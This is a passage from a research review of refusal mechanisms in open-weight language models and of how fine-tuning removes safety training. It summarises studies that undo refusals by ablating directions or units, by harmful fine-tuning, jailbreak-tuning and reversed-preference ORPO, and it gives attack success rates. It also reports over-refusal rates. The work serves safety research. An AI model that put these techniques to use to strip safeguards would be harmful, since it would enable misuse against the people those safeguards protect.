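| Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety-critical | 1.3% | 84% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Utility-critical | 13.3% | 48% | 42.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Redundant | 14.8% | 19% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | – | 29% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Safety-critical | 1.4% | 93% | 57.6% |
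| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Utility-critical | 6.8% | 24% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Redundant | 6.6% | 24% | 60.8% |

Removing 1.3% of the units undid most refusals. Li and Kim compared this with removing redundant units, which is a weak control because they had picked those units for contributing little to anything. Removing a random 1.3% would be a fairer comparison.

The result also shows what safety depends on, not what training changed. Li and Kim say that safety relies on these units but is not constructed by them. About 70% of the units in Llama 2 7B Chat served both safety and general ability. When Li and Kim traced the safety-critical 1.3% of units back to the base model, 1.14 percentage points came from units that were already useful for general tasks. Safety training seems to have repurposed units that were already in use and left most of the unused ones alone.

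Another of their experiments suggests that the effect reaches the earliest layers. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety training, then gave each a harmful request followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. At each layer, they measured how far each opening moved the activations from those for the request alone. The difference between the two distances was large at every layer of the safety-trained model. In the other model, it was smaller and grew gradually over the first eight layers. Measuring these distances doesn't test causation, but the results are hard to reconcile with a change confined to a few middle layers.

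### Several directions with a shared core

Researchers still use the refusal direction, but few now treat it as the whole mechanism. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

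Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse, and the refusals differed mainly in style. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced answers stressing that it isn't human, while others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. But at the strengths used in the main results, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, so the test could not show much difference between them. Joad and colleagues saw broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths, with the non-safety directions taking effect a little more gradually.

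On a shared pool of prompts, removing the main safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and 14.1% of Llama's. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81.1% and 69.5%. The exact size of this gap is doubtful, because the paper also reports that refusals on the safety datasets collapsed when the safety direction was removed, which doesn't fit well with the 1.8% figure.

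Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features that were active in many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. Mixing many kinds of prompt would tend to preserve the core and average out the tail, which may be why the mixed direction had so much more effect.

Some of the geometric differences could reflect the topics of the prompts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic with 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had a question the model couldn't answer, such as one about a fictional person, and a request it should decline for safety reasons. The other two prompts were acceptable versions of these. Subtracting each acceptable version from its counterpart gave one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for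 safety refusals.

Across six models, the two directions were most similar between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, where their cosine reached 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on their common direction. This restates the cosine result, because two unit vectors with cosine $c$ each have a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ on the line halfway between them.

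The overlap was uneven. Probes trained on safety refusals correctly identified 80–86% of the knowledge cases, but probes trained on knowledge refusals correctly identified only 58–63% of the safety cases. Features specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first computes the decision to refuse and then the reason for refusing.

Three of the six models had received extra training on both kinds of refusal. This training slightly lowered the peak cosine in each family, for example from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama 3 8B. It evidently left the shared direction in place but made the two kinds of refusal a little more distinct.

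### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A direction computed by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts mixes recognising that a request is harmful with refusing it. A chat model normally does both for the harmful prompts and neither for the harmless ones, so the averages can't separate the two. Cases where the model does only one are more useful for distinguishing them.

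In 2025, Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and colleagues used interventions to show that a model's harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, as *Minionese* describes. They took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

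Token position therefore matters as well as depth. Arditi and colleagues took activations from the tokens after the instruction, where the model is preparing to answer. Joad and colleagues ran their sparse autoencoders on the token just before the answer, so the shared core they found probably has more to do with deciding to refuse than with recognizing a harmful request. But the safety layers are defined by how well a model distinguishes malicious questions from normal ones, which is closer to recognition.

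Choosing different prompts also helps separate refusal from harmfulness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails and subtracts the average activation for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. This ties the direction more closely to whether the model refuses, but the direction still partly reflects harmfulness, since the refused prompts are probably more harmful on average.

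### What comes from the base model

A model could learn from ordinary text to recognise harmful requests, but learn to refuse them reliably only in post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) provides some evidence for this, although it tested the model's handling of facts, not its recognition of harm.

Activation patching was used to map where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process facts. Llama's maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Post-training also preserved the direction that separates true from false statements. Probes trained on the base model classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as probes trained on the instruct model itself.

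For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the post-trained models. Du and colleagues then tested whether a direction from one model would work in another. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused when they removed each direction on harmful prompts or added it on harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
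|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |

The SFT model here is Tulu 3, which a different group trained from the same base model as Meta's Instruct version. Its refusal direction worked in the Instruct model, although neither model was trained from the other. The two training runs seem to have reached related solutions because they share a base model or because the refusals in their training data are worded similarly.

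The base model had some capacity for refusal. It refused 21% of the harmful prompts, and the refusal direction taken from it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless ones. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a direction from an instruct model made a base model refuse. One plausible reading is that the base model can already turn a strong enough signal into a refusal, and post-training makes harmful requests produce that signal.

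The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the transfer tests. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each model, so part of the mismatch could come from comparing different layers, if the chosen layers differed. Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions layer by layer and also found that post-training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's.

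### Refusal across the OLMo 2 checkpoints

The released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B let researchers follow refusal through a full post-training pipeline. Labunets estimated a refusal direction at every layer of the base, SFT, DPO, first RLVR and final Instruct checkpoints, and tested refusal on 60 harmful prompts.

The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. From SFT onwards, every checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals. The SFT, DPO and RLVR directions were closely aligned with the final model's across layers. Their lengths and the stable rank of the underlying activations also followed similar curves. SFT therefore established most of the geometry, and the later stages largely preserved it.

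Removing the direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than after DPO or RLVR, so the later stages still changed something. Du and colleagues' results are similar. Removing their SFT model's own direction lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%, while the same test left the Instruct model with a refusal rate of 1%. Both SFT models may have had other mechanisms for refusing that later training made less important, but neither study tested this.

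The difference can't be attributed to DPO or RLVR themselves because, as Labunets points out, the checkpoints differ in objective, data and optimisation history. A change after DPO could come from the DPO loss, the preference pairs or simply more training. Each checkpoint also inherits the changes made in earlier stages. The refusal direction may have survived reinforcement learning because that stage barely changed the weights, rather than because of any special property of the method.

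To isolate one stage, developers would need several runs from the same SFT checkpoint. They could train one copy with DPO on pairs that include refusals, another with DPO on pairs that don't, and a third with SFT on the same preferred answers for the same number of steps. Comparing the two DPO runs would show the effect of the refusal data, and comparing DPO with SFT would show the effect of the objective.

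The comparison between the base and SFT models has a separate problem. Altaf found that the SFT model started from a checkpoint on a separate branch, not from the main release of the base model. Labunets lists the main release's repository as the source of the base model. If the analysis used the default branch, the comparison includes differences between two pretraining checkpoints as well as the changes made by SFT. The comparisons from SFT onwards aren't affected.

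Labunets also proposes a reason why a single direction has so much influence: refusals in training data often begin with the same word. For an activation $h$ in the last layer, the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first token $t$ is

$$g = -w_t + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output matrix's vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. Training moves $h$ against the gradient, towards $w_t$. If every refusal begins with "I", all the examples push in nearly the same direction.

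The stable rank of the matrix that records each example's first token depends on how varied those tokens are. Without scaling by the maximum, it equals one divided by the share of examples with the most common first token. It is 1 if all examples start with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four first tokens.

Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using sets of refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Each comparison used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied first words spread the refusal activations over more directions, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and made removing a single direction less effective.

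This is a small experiment on a model that had already learned to refuse, and the runs needed different numbers of steps. But because every run used the same questions, it is better evidence about cause than the released checkpoints are. The result may depend on how a developer words the refusals as well as on the training objective.

### The same base models with SFT, reasoning and ORPO

Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of methods for training refusal. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B with plain SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO. Reasoning SFT added GPT-4o's explanation of why a request was safe or harmful.

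The paper describes the training data as fixed, but ORPO used different data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 from BeaverTails. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails, because it needs a rejected answer for each preferred one. Its data therefore had a much larger share of safety examples. With three passes through the data and 128 examples per step, ORPO trained for about 260 steps, compared with about 470 for each kind of SFT.

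Those differences may explain some of its strong safety results. In the table, jailbreak ASR comes from 2,000 adversarial requests, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model declined.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak ASR | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
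| Gemma 2 9B | Jailbreak ASR | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak ASR | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

To see where refusal appears, Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer and divided it by the average size of the activations there. Without that step, the direction would seem to grow in later layers just because the residual stream does. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs with the largest effects on refusal. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the original ranking of components and the rankings from resampled prompts, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

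| Model | Method | Layers where the direction is largest | Component with the largest effect | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (32 layers) | SFT | 22–27 | Head 25, layer 30 | 0.75 |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | Gradual rise, no sharp peak | MLP, layer 31 | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | 22–27 | MLP, layer 29 | 0.63 |
| Gemma (42 layers) | SFT | 27–31 | MLP, layer 40 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | 24–26 and 36–37 | MLP, layer 39 | 0.93 |
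| Gemma | ORPO | Late layers | MLP, layer 38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen (36 layers) | SFT | 22–30 | MLP, layer 32 | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | Gradual rise to 31–35 | MLP, layer 31 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | 22–30 | MLP, layer 32 | 0.87 |

The peaks for SFT and ORPO in Llama and Qwen lie roughly 60–85% of the way through the network, though Nguyen and colleagues describe them as being in the middle layers. These peaks are deeper than the layers where interventions worked best in OLMo. The locations needn't match, because the direction can keep growing after the layers that effectively determine whether the model refuses.

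In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning SFT. In Gemma, the directions from all three methods partly converged in layers 13 to 21. In Qwen, only those from SFT and ORPO did so, and Llama showed the least convergence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's pattern may have arisen because it learned from a larger model, but they didn't test this.

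A refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt could look different after reasoning SFT even if the same mechanism produces the eventual refusal. A model trained to reason first often begins by assessing the request, so at the end of the prompt it may be about to start that assessment instead of a refusal. This would be a simpler explanation than the conclusion that reasoning SFT creates a different kind of refusal mechanism. Measuring the direction again after the reasoning would help to settle which explanation is right.

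The shift from attention heads to MLPs occurred only in Llama. After SFT, the component with the largest effect was head 25 in layer 30, at −0.33. The negative sign means that this head suppressed refusal. Its effect weakened to −0.20 with reasoning SFT and −0.15 with ORPO. The MLP in layer 31 reached +0.90 with reasoning SFT, while ORPO spread smaller effects over several MLPs. Because the most influential head had been suppressing refusal, the shift doesn't mean that MLPs replaced attention heads in producing it.

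In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave all the tested components similar positive effects, from 0.24 to 0.47, which helps explain why the components' rankings were unstable. Reasoning SFT had more uneven effects, with −0.44 for the MLP in layer 39 and little from attention. In Qwen, MLPs dominated with every method. Qwen may also have started from a different point. The paper describes it as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, which suggests it had already been post-trained.

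The late location of all nine top components is partly a consequence of the method. Nguyen and colleagues replaced a layer's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, and scored the effect as

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the gap between the model's scores for a refusing and a complying first token. Replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer gives $\Delta_\ell = 1$ automatically, because the output then depends only on the harmless run. Scores therefore tend to be high near the output wherever the decision was made. The search for components covered only the five layers with the highest scores in each model. Every top component falls in the final fifth of the network, the region that Arditi and colleagues excluded to avoid finding parts that merely write the opening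 words of a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues also added the refusal direction at different layers to see where it had the most influence. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, adding it at layers 22 to 26, close to where the direction was relatively largest, lowered jailbreak ASR from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the five layers with the highest patching scores lowered ASR only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions barely changed in either test. In Qwen after SFT, adding it at the layers where the direction was largest again lowered ASR more, from 32.8% to 5.6%. But accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 59% to 30%, so some of that reduction may have come from damage to the model.

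## How easily does further fine-tuning remove what each method installed?

In 2023, several groups found that a small amount of further training could stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this with a few harmful examples, and found that even ordinary training data could weaken a model's safeguards. Xianjun Yang and colleagues used 100 harmful examples. Meta had invested heavily in the safety of Llama 2-Chat, including through RLHF, but in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) sharply reduced refusals in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. They used LoRA on one graphics card, with a budget of less than $200.

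Researchers have not yet found a post-training method that produces refusals that survive a determined effort to remove them by fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether some methods produce more durable refusals than others, because most tests start from finished chat models whose developers combined several methods.

### TamperBench

In the broadest test so far, *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary base and post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

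Each model went through nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, including a multilingual version and three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combine harmful fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreak prompts. The last altered the model's internal activations as it ran, without changing the weights.

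For each combination of model and tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, fell by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and a model that badly damaged may be of little practical use. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

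The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. For the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across all models when it could change every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so limiting the rank of the update gave almost no protection. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but less.

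Larger models were no safer in a smaller experiment with 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The comparison between base and post-trained models bears most directly on what post-training installs. The table gives average harmfulness after malicious tampering, as scored by a small evaluator model trained for the purpose.

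| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training seems to have made the Qwen models slightly more resistant to tampering and the Llama models less resistant. But the harmfulness score reflects both a model's willingness to comply and the quality of its answers. After malicious tampering, the 8B models that had been through their developer's full post-training refused about as often as their base versions. Both versions of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B refused 10% in its base version and 11% in its post-trained version. The instruct version of Llama scored as more harmful mainly because it wrote better answers. Some smaller models did differ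 in refusals. The post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15%, compared with 9% for its base version, while in Llama 3 1B the base version refused more.

Small models can also look more robust than they are. Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused at nearly the same rate as Qwen3-8B-Base, but had a lower harmfulness score (0.76 against 0.84 on the benchmark's main evaluator) because its answers were less useful.

TamperBench measures how bad the worst case gets, not how much training it takes to get there. Two models could both end at 0.85 even if one needed ten times as many examples. The results also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO or RLHF, because the Llama models were trained with a mixture of methods and the details of Qwen's and Mistral's safety training aren't public.

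### What is known for each method

No study found for this report trains one base model to refuse by several methods on matched data and then fine-tunes every version further in the same way. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained with SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO would be a natural starting point for such a study, although their ORPO runs used different data.

The closest evidence is in an appendix to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which repeats the paper's analysis on a Llama 3.2 1B model made safer with DPO. The safety training lowered the model's harmfulness score from 4.13 to 3.41, and fine-tuning on data contaminated with harmful examples raised it to 3.65, undoing about a third of the improvement. The paper concludes that the geometry it studies doesn't depend on the alignment method, but this doesn't show whether durability does.

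*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a much larger effect for fine-tuning meant to make refusal last beyond the opening words of an answer. It tested whether the model would still refuse when its answer already contained 100 tokens of harmful text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the larger set of results in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They further trained four released chat models on the same 390 harmful questions with unsafe answers, then measured attack success rate (ASR) on 1,900 other questions by a majority vote of three AI judges. The table collects the results.

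| Model | Safety training | Later training | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deep Alignment" model | Fine-tuning to refuse partway through an answer | 50 steps on ordinary instructions | 90% refused | 10% refused | *Any-Depth Alignment* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO | Data contaminated with harmful examples | Harmfulness 3.41 | Harmfulness 3.65 | *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* |
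| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT and DPO | SFT on 390 harmful examples, with LoRA | ASR 35% | ASR 74% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4 9B Chat | SFT and RLHF | Same | ASR 25% | ASR 75% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | SFT and RLHF | Same | ASR 2% | ASR 9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Mostly undisclosed | Same | ASR 53% | ASR 78% | Zhang and colleagues |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The first two rows use different measures and different later training, so we can learn little about SFT and DPO by comparing them. Only the last four rows are comparable with one another, and they suggest that a method's name is a poor predictor of how easily later fine-tuning removes its effects. GLM-4 and Gemma 2 both went through SFT and then RLHF, yet the same fine-tuning took GLM-4 to 75% and left Gemma 2 at 9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that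 the safety data made the difference, but the developers haven't released it.

The table also has no row for RLHF alone. RLHF normally follows SFT, so the refusals may come from either stage. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, refusal was already in place after SFT, which is a reason to be careful about crediting RLHF.

### The objective of the later training

Gemma 2's apparent resistance to losing its refusals depended on which fine-tuning method Zhang and colleagues used. They repeated the experiment with six adapter-based methods and with full fine-tuning. For DPO and ORPO, they reversed the usual preference pairs, marking the unsafe answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the four most informative methods. The averages for the other three models were calculated from the paper's figures.

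| Later training | Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| SFT | LoRA | 8.9% | 75.7% |
| SFT | All | 51.3% | 77.7% |
| DPO | LoRA | 22.6% | 47.9% |
| ORPO | LoRA | 79.6% | 74.1% |

On Gemma 2, ORPO with an adapter holding less than 1% of the parameters did more damage than SFT on the whole model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the objective is the key factor and that training more parameters isn't enough to overcome strong safeguards. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well, since DPO and ORPO used the same data, learning rate and adapter rank but produced very different results on all four models.

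The number of trainable parameters also mattered, though less than the change from SFT to ORPO. Going from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised Gemma 2's ASR by 42 percentage points. ORPO's overall lead over full SFT, 75.4% to 71.1%, comes entirely from Gemma 2. On the other three models, ORPO and both kinds of SFT were within a few points of one another on average. The learning rate for SFT was also almost seven times that for the preference methods, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect the learning rate.

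ORPO is probably strong because its loss contains the SFT loss. It trains the model to imitate the unsafe answer and also makes the refusal less likely, while SFT directly does only the first. DPO does both somewhat less forcefully, because it only has to widen the gap between the two answers relative to the starting model. A model can satisfy DPO's objective by making refusals less likely without learning to write the unsafe answer.

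Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Gemma 2 by translating the residual stream at each layer into the words it would produce if the network stopped there. On one harmful prompt, the original model showed words of apology from layer 27 of 42 onwards. These words remained after SFT with LoRA, but DPO replaced them with expressions of doubt, and ORPO replaced them with harmful content from about layer 30. This fits the explanation, but a single prompt is weak evidence.

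The objective also matters when comparing reinforcement learning with SFT. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares harmful SFT with harmful GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models and Ministral 8B. GRPO made the models more harmful than SFT did and reduced their general ability less. Even at a very low learning rate, SFT removed less of the safety training and reduced general ability more, and using LoRA didn't eliminate this trade-off. This fits the smaller weight changes and better-preserved abilities that Rajani and colleagues found with GRPO, and the advantage applies to harmful goals too.

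### Putting the refusals back

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily refusals can be restored after fine-tuning removes them, using Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and 950 examples from a public safety dataset. The methods ranked differently in this test. DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama, except after SFT with LoRA or its compressed variant QLoRA, but it also reduced general ability the most.

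Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. The refusals they trained the models to abandon followed a few templates, which are easy to target. A safety dataset contains varied pairs of answers, one merely less harmful than the other. The researchers argue that with such data, imitating the better answers teaches surface wording, while comparing the answers in each pair teaches a more general preference. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by restoring safety with equally uniform refusals.

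When Gemma 2 had resisted the harmful training, further safety training by SFT with LoRA or by ORPO made it less safe. This is probably because the new safety data was weaker than Google's, so the extra training mostly disrupted refusals that already worked.

The data mattered as well as the method. Training on a second public dataset lowered Llama's ASR only from 74% to 63% in the first round. When Zhang and colleagues alternated harmful and safety training for five rounds with ORPO, each kind of training generally became less effective, with ASR drifting down after harmful training and up after safety training. The same happened when both kinds used the same questions and answers with the preferences swapped, so reversing the training evidently doesn't return a model to where it started.

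### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for why safety training is so fragile. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that after a disturbance such as further fine-tuning, they tend to fall back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to pretraining using so much more data.

Their argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits. One can therefore treat training on several datasets as compressing them all with one limited code. If a small new dataset takes up some of the code's capacity, the existing datasets lose out, and it is cheapest to let the smallest one lose most. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

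$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the weaker one stretches further. If pretraining used a million times as much data as safety training, further fine-tuning would damage the fit to the safety data about a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

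They tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back towards its starting point should be easier than moving it further away. They ran SFT on three Llama base models with three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. Then they trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. The loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, which would be easier to imitate regardless of direction.

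The second prediction, called rebound, is that models with more safety training should lose its effect faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started the second stage safer, but their safety dropped more steeply and ended up lower. The lower endpoint is surprising, while a steeper drop is expected in a model that has further to fall. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and it was stronger in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

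Elasticity explains why alignment is fragile in general better than it explains differences between methods. The theorem treats all the data as if the model had compressed it together, so it leaves out the order of training, the objective and the learning rate. It would predict that SFT and DPO on equal amounts of data are equally easy to undo. It also doesn't obviously explain why Gemma 2's alignment barely changed under SFT but broke down completely under ORPO on the same questions. Ji and colleagues used only SFT for their own safety training.

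### The trace that earlier training leaves

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that models rebound but dispute what they rebound to. In their account, a model can go back to behaving as it did before safety training and still carry a lasting effect of that training.

They follow the probability $s$ that the model's answer will be safe. Let $q^+$ be the distribution of the next token among answers that turn out safe, $q^-$ the same for unsafe answers, and $p$ the distribution in the new training data. In the simplest case, where learning in one context doesn't spill over into others and safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, a small step of SFT changes $s$ in proportion to

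$$s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{(q^+-q^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,s\,\|q^+\|^2+(1-s)\,\|q^-\|^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on whether the new data looks more like the model's safe answers or its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current state. It pulls a mostly safe model towards unsafe answers and a mostly unsafe one towards safe answers, so it is not specifically a pull back towards pretraining.

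The squared terms measure how narrow each set of answers is. Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers begin with any of ten words equally often, which makes $\|q^-\|^2$ equal to 0.1. If every refusal begins with the same word, $\|q^+\|^2$ is 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If refusals are spread evenly over four opening words, $\|q^+\|^2$ is 0.25 and the force is −0.225 + 0.01, or about −0.22. Varied refusals should therefore be harder to remove. The formula also suggests why harmless data can weaken safety. Text that resembles neither kind of answer has a driving force near zero, which leaves the rebound force unopposed.

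Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals, which ranged from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster when fine-tuned further, whether on unsafe data or on ordinary instructions. This agrees with Labunets' finding that refusals with more varied first words are harder to switch off by removing one direction. The wording of the refusals may matter more for durability than the choice between SFT and a preference method, but no experiment has varied both.

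Further fine-tuning removed harmful behaviour as well as safety. Models that had become broadly harmful through narrow fine-tuning lost most of that behaviour after a few steps on benign data.

Huang and colleagues added a third stage to find the trace. They trained base models towards safety for different lengths of time, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, even though all began the third stage with similar scores. The pattern held for safety, film reviews and the broadly harmful behaviour, each tested with three random seeds.

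This is a problem for the strong form of the elasticity account, in which fine-tuning returns the model to its earlier state. Ji and colleagues define that return by how closely the model's outputs match, so their measure can't detect a difference that appears only in later training. Because of the trace, a model trained to misbehave and then repaired may also pass every behavioural test and still go back to misbehaving quickly.

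To protect published weights, a model would need to forget more slowly, not just relearn faster. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer to showing slower forgetting. It compares two versions of a model, one trained on safety-related data in the last part of pretraining and the other on ordinary web text. After the same SFT, the two refused at similar rates, with the safety version slightly lower overall. Both then went through the same DPO stage on general preference data. The safety version lost less of its refusal and finished with the higher rate, a difference that the refusal rates after SFT did not predict. The results cover three seeds.

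The DPO stage in that experiment was ordinary post-training, so the result doesn't establish that the advantage would survive deliberate removal. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only SFT on modest amounts of data and has not yet been extended to DPO or reinforcement learning. They checked whether training curves had the predicted shape but did not measure the two forces.

### Training meant to resist removal

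Several groups have tried to build in resistance before publishing the weights. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. In outline, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight general ability gets. Representation Noising, from 2024, works on the internal representations instead. It pushes those of harmful text towards random noise in all layers, to leave later training less to build on.

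According to *SDD* (2025), Booster and T-Vaccine perturb the model during safety training to make it less sensitive to harmful data. SDD pairs harmful questions with good answers to unrelated ones, which is meant to make any later training on harmful data ruin the model's general ability. *Antibody* (2026) tries to place the model where its loss on harmful examples is flat, so that those examples produce only weak gradients.

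According to a review by Casper and colleagues that TamperBench cites, developers of defences against adversarial fine-tuning have claimed that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of model, the most resistant withstood several hundred steps.

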